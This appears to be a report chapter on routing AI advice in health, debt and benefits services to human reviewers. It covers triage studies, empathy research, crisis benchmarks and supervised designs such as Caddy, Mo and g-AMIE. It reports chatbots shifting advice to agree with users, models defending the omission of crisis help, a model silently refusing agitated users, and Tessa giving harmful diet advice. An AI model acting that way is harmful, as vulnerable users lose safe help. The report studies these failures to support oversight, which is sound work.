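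### Judging urgency: the ChatGPT Health study

An AI system can have the facts and identify the condition, yet still misjudge what to do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health version of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added test results or examination findings. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total.

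The chatbot, which ran on a small version of GPT-5, had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had agreed on the right level, or on two acceptable levels for borderline cases.

In clear emergencies, 33 of the chatbot's 64 responses (52%) recommended care that was not urgent enough. Of the 128 patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 83 to a doctor and none to the emergency department.

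The 52% figure drew a lot of press coverage, but it rests on 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. Still, its explanations of the asthma case show that it recognised a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

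An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that users can answer follow-up questions and add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they forced a single choice, but argue that real users provide less information than the study's scenarios did and would be unlikely to get better results.

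Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the objection to a test. They took the original scenarios, without the 16 variations, and gave them to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same four emergency descriptions, the share of responses that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

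- 17% with the original prompt
- 50% when the patient wrote in everyday language and the model answered freely
- 21% when the patient wrote in everyday language and the model had to pick one level.

Every free-text answer that counted as an error told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. Many added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The scale had no option for such answers, so the scorers recorded them as "within 24–48 hours". The doctor who checked a sample of the scoring also disagreed with the original label for asthma and thought seeing a doctor soon could be appropriate.

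This is a strong reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which AI misses emergencies. But it doesn't show that the models reliably recognise them. Under every format, most responses rated the symptoms-only version of the asthma case as less than an emergency. Only one doctor checked the scoring, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Like the original researchers, they never let the patient reply.

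The health company Verily tested its assistant, built on GPT-5.4-mini, in conversations with software playing the patient. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, reports that the assistant recommended too little urgency in 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), exceeding the 5% limit the company had set. This result is fairly believable because Verily was reporting its own product's failure, though simulated patients probably describe their symptoms more clearly than sick people do.

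### Agreement, obstacles and values

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether other people's opinions influence the chatbot. Some patients added that someone else, such as a friend, had said their symptoms were nothing serious or a false alarm. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. This is probably because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them.

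The effect was modest. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable, and remarks had no significant effect in clear cases. Hua and colleagues found that, without special instruction, models corrected a patient's dangerous plan, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms, in eight of nine conversations. Neither study tested a user who argues for half an hour. A tenant who wants to hear that skipping the rent is fine may well keep rephrasing the question until the answer changes, so a service could treat repeated rephrasing as a sign that a person should review the conversation.

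Correct advice can also be impossible to follow. When patients in the ChatGPT Health study mentioned trouble with insurance, transport or work, the urgency of the chatbot's recommendations didn't change significantly. This is partly right, since an asthma attack is just as dangerous for someone without a car, but that person still has to get to the hospital. The study scored only the urgency, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot's explanations helped patients work out how to get there.

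People often don't follow urgent advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, cites research by Judson and colleagues in which 53% of the patients a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, and others presumably couldn't go or didn't believe the tool.

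Software can do more about obstacles than it usually does. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests, the models told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if they couldn't check. The last condition makes the advice usable for someone without a meter. Other obstacles need a person who can act. For example, if the tenant is too exhausted to ring the card companies, an adviser can make the call.

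Questions that depend on a person's values raise a different problem, because expertise can't settle them. In the borderline medical cases, doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 61% of the time, and 73% when the choice was between seeing a doctor within 48 hours and going to the emergency department. A frightened person who lives alone might prefer to go now, while someone with small children and no insurance might prefer to wait. The chatbot chose without asking what the person preferred, though the study's format gave it little alternative.

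A reviewer doesn't know the user's values either, and may quietly substitute their own, as the human advisers did when they recommended portfolios resembling their own. The GP writing for Gavi describes a consultation as partly about exploring uncertainty and negotiating decisions. A reviewer's job here is similar: to help the user see what they would give up with each option, and then let them choose. A chatbot can also set out the options, which may be enough for a small decision.

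### Why complexity is a poor test

Complexity is not a reliable way to decide which questions go to the software and which go to a person, though many services would use it. MyCity failed at simple questions, and there is good evidence that AI systems can match or beat professionals at some hard ones.

In *SymptomAI*, doctors read 517 of the conversations and listed possible diagnoses, and other doctors compared those lists with the AI's without knowing who had written which. A list counted as right if the patient's reported diagnosis was among its top five. When only one of the two lists was right, it was the AI's about two and a half times as often as the doctor's. The AI did about as well as the doctors when the doctors felt confident, and clearly better when they didn't. A rule that sends difficult cases to a person could therefore send them to someone less likely than the AI to get them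 right.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors, who could only read the transcripts and couldn't examine anyone or ask their own questions. But a reviewer who reads a finished conversation is in much the same position. Two other caveats are that most of the researchers work at Google and that the patients reported their own diagnoses.

Smaller tests of triage also had mixed results. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found that ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies in a set of scenarios, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one and offered a call with a nurse instead. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended care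 that wasn't urgent enough, particularly in acute cases. Across the studies in the October review, the rate of this error ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the tools.

This evidence is all medical, so a benefits or tax service shouldn't assume its own system would do as well. It should run the same kind of comparison, testing its system against its own advisers on the same questions. Difficulty alone is a weak reason to involve a person. Software may handle a long tax calculation with complete facts more safely than a short question about whether to leave a job.

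### A procedure for sorting questions

Four questions, based on the failures above, are better than "is it complex?" for deciding when a person is needed. A service should test them on its own past cases before relying on them.

1. **If the advice is wrong, can the user undo the harm?** Consider what happens if the user follows this particular answer, and how soon. A late fee is usually recoverable, but a missed court deadline may not be.
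2. **Are the facts complete?** If not, the software should ask. If the user doesn't know, or the answers conflict, a person should find out.
3. **Does the answer depend on values?** If so, the software should set out the options without choosing. For a decision that is hard to reverse, it should also offer a conversation with a person.
4. **Can the user spot an error?** Some answers are easy to check against an official page or a calculator. An omission, such as a benefit nobody mentioned, is almost invisible.

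The case for involving a person is strongest when the user couldn't spot an error and the harm it causes would be hard to undo. Either condition alone is less worrying. A user who sees the wrong date in a letter to their landlord can correct it before sending it, and someone whose budget is slightly wrong will find out next month and adjust.

There are two exceptions. When waiting is dangerous, the software should give the safe instruction before any review. And a reviewer who is no better than the software at a certain kind of question adds delay without adding safety, so the service also needs evidence of whether its reviewers do better. Turning the four answers into exact rules and thresholds is a separate job.

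Suppose someone asks how long it will take to clear £1,200 on a credit card at 20% interest, paying £100 a month. The answer is 14 months, provided they stop using the card. Nobody needs to review this answer, because a mistake would do little harm, the question includes all the facts needed, it involves no value judgement, and any online calculator can confirm the result.

Suppose a café owner in New York asks what the minimum wage is. This is also an easy question, but the owner can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right, and a wrong answer could leave staff underpaid for months. A link to the city's or state's current figure would let the owner check the answer, and regular tests would show whether the chatbot gives that figure correctly. Having a person review every such answer would waste the reviewer's time.

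Part of the tenant's question is nearly as simple. "Pay the rent first" is the cautious answer, because wrongly putting the rent first is much easier to undo than an eviction. The software can give that answer at once, as long as it checks that the tenant would still have enough for food and heating.

For the rest of the case, the software doesn't have the facts and should ask the tenant for them. If the tenant is in arrears or has recently lost income, a debt adviser should take over, because the harm from poor advice is hard to undo and the tenant has no way of noticing that the chatbot has overlooked a benefit or a deadline. The choice may also depend on the tenant's values, for instance if the options include borrowing from a relative or moving somewhere cheaper. The adviser can talk those options through without deciding for the tenant.

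The four questions don't properly cover the tenant's remark about not sleeping. The tenant didn't ask for advice about it, so there is no answer to check, and a service needs another way to decide whether a person should respond.

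## Deciding when distress calls for a person

Responding well to the tenant's remark about not sleeping and having nobody to talk to takes three abilities that people often lump together as "emotional understanding". The first is writing a reply that sounds caring. The second is noticing distress that the user hasn't named. The third is acting on that distress by staying in the conversation, calling someone or changing the plan.

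A chatbot might reply, "That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry you're facing it alone." It might also detect a sign of distress and ask how long the tenant has been sleeping badly. But if it then suggests ringing six lenders before Friday, it hasn't acted on what it detected. AI systems are now very good at wording sympathetic replies but much less reliable at detecting distress and acting on it, so a kind reply is poor evidence that the user is getting safe help.

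### How caring the replies sound

In most experiments comparing AI and human replies, people find the AI's at least as caring. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compared two replies to each, one written by GPT-4 and one by a person. In the third experiment, with 247 raters, the human writers were trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The AI's replies scored higher for compassion on a five-point scale, by 0.83 points among raters who didn't know who had written each reply and by 0.38 points among those who did.

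Only five volunteers wrote replies, and they usually work on the phone. But doctors who chose to answer in writing did no better. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, asked 1,454 people to imagine they had posted a question on a medical forum and to rate one reply, from either a doctor or ChatGPT. When the replies were truthfully labelled, ChatGPT's scored 3.30 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' scored 2.58. Student coders, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the doctors' replies as far more hurried, by 1.82 standard deviations. Part of the AI's advantage is probably that it has no time pressure, and a reviewer in a busy debt service may sound hurried too.

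A meta-analysis cited in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that short AI replies were rated an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than human ones. A randomly chosen AI reply would therefore be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one roughly 65% of the time.

Most of this research uses single messages, and the raters are often onlookers. But in two experiments in the same paper, participants chose between a human and an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a live five-minute text chat with one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen the AI. A service therefore can't assume that a warm chatbot will satisfy someone who has just asked for a person.

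People also tend to choose a person even when they like the AI's replies more. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies of 148 to 196 participants each, who repeatedly chose between a reply from a human and one from an AI. They chose the human 57–62% of the time but rated the AI replies as more empathic. The pattern held when participants described events from their own lives, though the gap in ratings shrank to about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The humans were strangers, so the studies don't show how an AI compares with a friend.

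### Why the same words count for less from a machine

In an early experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (*AI can help people feel heard*, 2024), replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made people feel more heard than human replies did. But people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI, according to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested this label effect on a larger scale, in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human, but valued them less if they suspected that the human had used AI.

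More recent results are weaker. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice. In their first experiment, with 641 people, labelling the advice as written by AI or by a human made no significant difference. In the second, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page, and an AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of whether the author seemed to share the reader's feelings by 0.21. Advice actually written by AI still scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on quality than the human advice.

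The label effect may be a prejudice that will fade. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may be getting used to AI-written text. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* gives some support for this, finding that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

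AI support may also become less effective as people grow familiar with it and expect more empathy from it. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 people, of support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. AI support seemed effective partly because people expected little empathy from a machine and got more than they expected.

The other possibility is that people reasonably want someone who actually cares. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense, because a tip about repayment plans is just as useful whoever wrote it, but "I feel for you" is a claim about the writer, and many people doubt it can be true of a machine.

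But a wish for care can't explain the whole effect. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that an AI label also made medical advice seem less reliable, by 0.28 standard deviations. That looks like general distrust of AI, which will probably fade if people keep finding that the answers are right. The wish for someone who cares may well last longer, because better wording doesn't supply a person who would worry if the tenant stopped replying.

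Reis and colleagues also tried a third label, which attributed the advice to a human and an AI working together. People rated this advice no more empathic than advice labelled as AI-only. A reviewer who wants to comfort someone should probably write the message personally or phone them, instead of approving an AI draft.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees too readily) for three weeks became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one. They also turned to the AI more for advice, though they spent about as much time with other people. If users lose interest in talking to humans, a service that waits for them to ask for a person may miss some of those who need one most.

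### Noticing distress and acting on it

*DistressBench* (2026), by Rein, Oathout and colleagues, is the most detailed recent test of how AI systems respond to people in crisis. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also prepared a checklist for each conversation of what a good reply should do, usually by heavily revising an AI's draft. Three AI judges marked the replies against these checklists. On a sample, the judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

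The median model met 71.4% of the checklist, weighted by importance, and the best model met 88.4%. Models did much better at avoiding harm than at giving help:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
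| Offer suitable practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one item of practical help in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations closely, however, and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though the guidance was usually generic or incomplete. The other 5.5% offered none, and the replies were hardly any better when the user was already acting on suicidal thoughts than when they were still planning.

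To find out why models left things out, the researchers then showed each model its own reply beside one that met the missing item, and asked which was better to send. In cases accounting for 85% of the lost marks, the model correctly identified which reply met the item once it was given the item, but didn't otherwise rate that reply as better. Models' explanations often defended leaving out practical help. This may sometimes be the right choice, since not everyone who is sad needs a list of phone numbers. A service should still write down how it wants its chatbot to respond in a crisis, and not leave this to the model's judgement.

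A high score on the checklist doesn't guarantee a good reply, because longer replies tended to score higher. Half of Muse Spark 1.2's replies were longer than about 750 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis. Adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh.

Models differ enough that the choice of model matters. Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model, met only 20.2% of the items on recognising a crisis. *K-Bench* (2026), another test based on clinical standards, found that the leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore the risk. Safety filters can also cause problems. In DistressBench, one model returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

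Longer conversations are another weakness. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which an open model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as signs of suicide risk accumulated, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. In a preregistered study from July 2026, cited in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Kalinich and colleagues concluded that the course of a conversation makes models worse at detecting suicidal thoughts, relative to clinicians.

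The users in DistressBench were all looking for support, but the tenant mentioned sleep in passing while asking about rent. A debt chatbot will probably detect distress less often than these scores suggest, because it has to pick out one remark from a message about something else.

### Chatbots with staff behind them

Therabot is a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College in the US. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among Therabot's users. The difference was about 0.85–0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79–0.84 for anxiety and 0.63–0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms.

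In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised every reply and intervened when the chatbot wrote something inappropriate, such as medical advice, according to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. They read the replies after Therabot had sent them, so users could see a bad message before anyone corrected it. Staff contacted participants 15 times about safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, or about one contact for every four users. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, which describes a similar project, notes that the trial had no adverse events.

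The trial compared a supervised chatbot with a waiting list, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the chatbot, from the attention, or from knowing that clinicians were there. It also doesn't show that Therabot would be safe without supervision. Staff had more work than the 28 contacts, because they had to read everything to find the cases that needed them.

An automated detector reduces how much a person has to read. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed each alert and found that none justified a phone call. The researchers had deliberately made the detector sensitive. They had also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so a service open to everyone should expect more alerts and more real emergencies.

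Tessa is the best-known example of a support chatbot going wrong. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, announced that it was closing its helpline while promoting Tessa. The chatbot had originally used replies written in advance, but the company running it had since added generative AI. Within weeks of the announcement, users reported that Tessa was recommending weight loss and calorie counting, and the charity took it offline. Its replies were polite but didn't take account of who was asking, and advice that would be unremarkable in a fitness app can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

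### What general-purpose chatbots do in a crisis

Far more people in distress use ordinary chatbots than therapy chatbots. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), based on data OpenAI released in late 2025.

The simplest response is to direct the user to a crisis line. ChatGPT recommends 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its chatbot, Claude, would show a banner with crisis contacts when a detector found signs of suicide risk. This is quick and reveals nothing to anyone else, but the user still has to contact the crisis line.

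In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. If its software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the situation and can notify the parents. The month before, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

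Staff also review some adults' conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that reviewers could report imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not then referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. That may reduce the risk on its platform, but it doesn't connect a distressed teenager with anyone.

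In May 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an option that lets a user name someone in advance for ChatGPT to alert if it detects a serious safety risk. When NPR's journalists tried it in September 2026, they found it hard to find. ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations, though OpenAI said it was working on that. The company told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

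Some of the people the feature is meant for support it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that people in her peer-support groups had wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be especially reluctant to name a contact.

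Letting users choose whom to alert, if anyone, addresses much of the privacy objection, but it leaves out people who can't bring themselves to name anybody. Alerting parents automatically covers more people, but a parent may be violent, or the alert may reveal something the teenager isn't ready to share.

False alarms do harm too, and even a good detector will produce many because most conversations aren't emergencies. A frightened friend might call the police about someone who was only writing a sad short story. After that, the user may never mention suicide to a chatbot again, even when they need help. When there is time, an alert should go first to a trained reviewer, and the user should know in advance who might receive it and what that person would see.

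### Signs of distress in conversations about something else

A debt, university or benefits service can't simply copy the crisis features of a general chatbot. Many of its users are upset for good reason, and most of them need help with the problem they came about. Here are some signs that should make the service consider bringing in a person, which it should check against its own past conversations:

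| What the user might write | Why it matters | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't keep myself safe tonight." | The danger may be immediate. | Give emergency and crisis contacts at once, and bring in a trained person without waiting for the user to ask. |
| "My family would be better off without me and my debts." | Feeling like a burden can be a sign of suicidal thoughts. | Ask directly about suicide, give crisis contacts and bring in a person. |
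| "What happens to my student loan if I die?" | This may be ordinary planning, or something else. | Answer, then ask what prompted the question. |
| "I've stopped opening letters from the benefits office." | The user may be unable to follow a plan and may miss a deadline. | Offer an adviser who can go through the letters with them. |
| "I failed the exam and haven't left my room since." | The user may be isolated and not eating or sleeping. | Ask how they are coping and whether anyone is with them, and offer a person. |
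| "My partner takes my benefits and mustn't know I asked." | Someone may be controlling or threatening the user. | Offer a trained person, and ask which ways of making contact are safe. |

Changes during the conversation also matter. Someone who began with long, careful messages and now sends single words may be exhausted, angry or just busy. The software can point out the change and ask whether the user wants to continue, pause or talk to someone. If several signs appear together, or the user doesn't answer the question, a person should review the conversation.

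A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking about suicide puts the idea in someone's head, though some services may worry that it does. When there is a real reason to ask, the software should use plain words, because a vague question such as "Are you okay?" is easy to brush off. It should also be prepared for the answer to be yes, with crisis contacts on the screen and a person expecting the case.

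Unless someone may be in danger, users should be free to decline to talk to a person, since those who chose the chatbot out of shame may leave if they are given no choice. If a user declines, the service can still respond to their distress, for example by cutting a list of ten tasks to the one that can't wait.

The software should first answer the tenant's question about the rent, then ask how long they have had trouble sleeping and how they are coping. If the reply suggests hopelessness, the software should ask directly about suicide and bring in someone trained to help. If the tenant can't sleep because card companies keep ringing, a debt adviser who gets the calls to stop may help more than a counsellor.

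## Choosing where the person stands in the process

A debt adviser could help the tenant with the rent, the missing benefit and the calls from card companies, but only if they see the case in time. Five systems that people have built show what the options involve. One drafts answers for debt and benefits advisers, and the other four deal with medical questions. All five ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken, so their error rates are out of date, but the time a busy person needs to read a conversation has probably changed much less.

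### A supervisor approves every draft

Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built it with the charity's branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. Before Caddy, a trainee with a difficult question messaged a supervisor and waited. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, based on a talk by Stuart Pearson from the branch, describes how rising demand left supervisors with more questions than they could answer. With Caddy, the process has five steps:

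1. The client explains the problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat software.
3. Caddy searches two approved sources, the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds comments if necessary, and approves or rejects it.
5. The adviser gets the approved answer and explains it to the client. If the supervisor rejected it, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead, according to *Introducing Caddy*.

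The client only ever talks to a person, which SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) presents as a central aim of the design.

*Caddy*, a summary by DSIT, the government department behind the incubator, reports early results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revising them, and approved answers came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. These last two figures are hard to judge because the summary doesn't give the number of advisers or identify who decided that an issue was resolved. Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, where supervisors could also pass on 80% of drafts unrevised and response time fell from ten minutes to four.

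The 80% figure measures how often supervisors accepted a draft, which can differ from how often the draft was right, because a supervisor who approves a wrong answer at the end of a long shift also raises the figure. But the remaining 20% is reasonable evidence that supervisors were checking the drafts, since about one in five didn't reach the adviser as Caddy had written it.

Stanford Justice Innovation gives two causes for the weaker drafts. The two sources didn't always cover specialised benefits and debt questions, and Caddy handled vague questions poorly. Some advisers also disliked waiting and wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, which the team was considering allowing for experienced advisers. The team also planned to build a bank of checked answers that could go out without a fresh review, perhaps even to clients. That would save a lot of time, though somebody would have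 to recheck the bank whenever benefit rates or the law changed.

A supervisor in this position can catch a wrong rule or a missing exception, but sees the case only through the adviser's question. If the adviser types "Should a client with card debts pay the rent first?", the supervisor can approve a good answer without learning that the client isn't sleeping. Caddy relies on the adviser, who is talking to the client, to notice such things. Two people who know different things therefore check each answer, which makes the check stronger but takes up the time of both.

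The government closed the Caddy pilot in 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the minister Ian Murray wrote that the closed pilots, including Caddy, had shown that AI can make work more efficient, and that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". None of the reported reasons was a failure of the supervisors' check. The government's *Frontline services* page lists Caddy as live, and the code is open source, so some offices may still use it. If an office switches to a general-purpose assistant, drafts won't go to a supervisor unless someone sets the tool up to send them.

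### Checking a message after the patient has read it

Four minutes is a short wait for an adviser on the phone, but a person chatting with software expects a reply in seconds. Alan, a French health and insurance company, tried to keep replies fast and still have a doctor check them. Its members could already ask doctors questions in an app, and in 2024 the company added a chatbot called Mo.

As *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes, Mo restated the patient's question and asked whether they wanted to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If they chose Mo, it replied at once. A GP then had 15 minutes to give each of Mo's messages one of four ratings, and the lowest rating hid the message from the patient. A GP who hid a message had to take over the conversation. GPs could also stop Mo at any other time, and once stopped it never resumed. Afterwards the GP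 reviewed the whole conversation and wrote to the patient to confirm or correct the advice and answer any remaining questions.

This is close to live monitoring, but the doctor doesn't have to watch continuously. However, patients see a bad message before anyone has checked it, as Therabot's users did.

A typical conversation would also be over well before the 15-minute deadline for checking its first message. The median reply time was 0.2 minutes for the service and 1.1 minutes for the patient. Mo sent 1,265 messages, or roughly four for each of the 298 completed conversations. At that pace, a typical conversation would last about six minutes. Many GPs may have rated messages much faster than the rule required, but if they didn't, the protection came mainly from the review at the end.

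The trial ran for three weeks in autumn 2024. Mo first sorted 1,566 conversations and excluded 640 (41%) because they were about insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. So software made the first safety decision, and a GP dealt with the excluded patients. The researchers then randomly chose about half of the other 926 conversations and offered those patients Mo. Of the patients who replied, 81% accepted.

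GPs rated 45 of Mo's messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They rated 95% of completed conversations good or excellent and considered none dangerous overall, though they flagged one for a potentially dangerous inaccuracy. Only about 20% of patients gave ratings. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those in the other group (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and reported about the same trust and empathy. Lizée and colleagues suggest that the doctor's message at the end helped maintain trust.

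The trial compared doctors alone with Mo plus doctors. Nobody used Mo without a doctor, so the results can't show what the checking added. The GPs who graded Mo were also responsible for the conversations, and no second doctor looked for errors they had missed. Five of the six authors work for Alan. They acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare but serious problems, and they leave the effect on doctors' workload to future research.

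Checking after the fact suits advice that people probably won't act on for a while. A patient whom Mo wrongly told to rest a sore knee for a week loses very little if the correction arrives ten minutes later. But the tenant might send the rent money to a card company within those ten minutes, and might not get it back.

### Collecting the facts first and giving the advice later

Asynchronous review avoids that danger by holding back the advice until a reviewer approves it. The software can still talk to the user straight away, as long as it only collects information. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE.

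The system's first part is an intake agent, which talks to the patient in three phases. First, it asks about the main problem, other symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, which it does not share, it then asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will see the conversation.

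A worried patient will ask what is wrong, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may answer. So a second part, the guardrail agent, checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues define individual advice as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a test, a medicine or a change in lifestyle. If the agent finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

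After the conversation, a third agent writes a note in a format that doctors already use, called SOAP:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports.
- **Objective:** measurements, examination findings and test results.
- **Assessment:** the likely diagnosis and the alternatives.
- **Plan:** tests, treatment and follow-up.

It writes these sections in order, so that the conclusions build on the facts, and then drafts a message to the patient.

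The reviewing doctor sees all of this on one screen, which the researchers designed with ten practising doctors. The full conversation is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and must then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Including the conversation is very important because a doctor who saw only the note couldn't spot its errors. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out a pain in the upper right of the abdomen and, partly for that reason, treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

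In the test, actors played 60 invented medical cases in text conversations. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career family doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (in the US, clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to avoid individual advice and write a note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the intake, and another group of doctors judged the results.

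| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intakes free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages the reviewer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| First diagnosis correct, as marked by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

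The 90% figure slightly understates how well the guardrail worked, because the evaluators never found a reply from g-AMIE that *definitely* contained individual advice. One borderline reply suggested keeping a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The boundary is blurry even for experts. When three people labelled earlier AI conversations, they agreed on 80% of the turns. A debt service would have the same trouble deciding whether "you may want to check when your rent is due" is advice.

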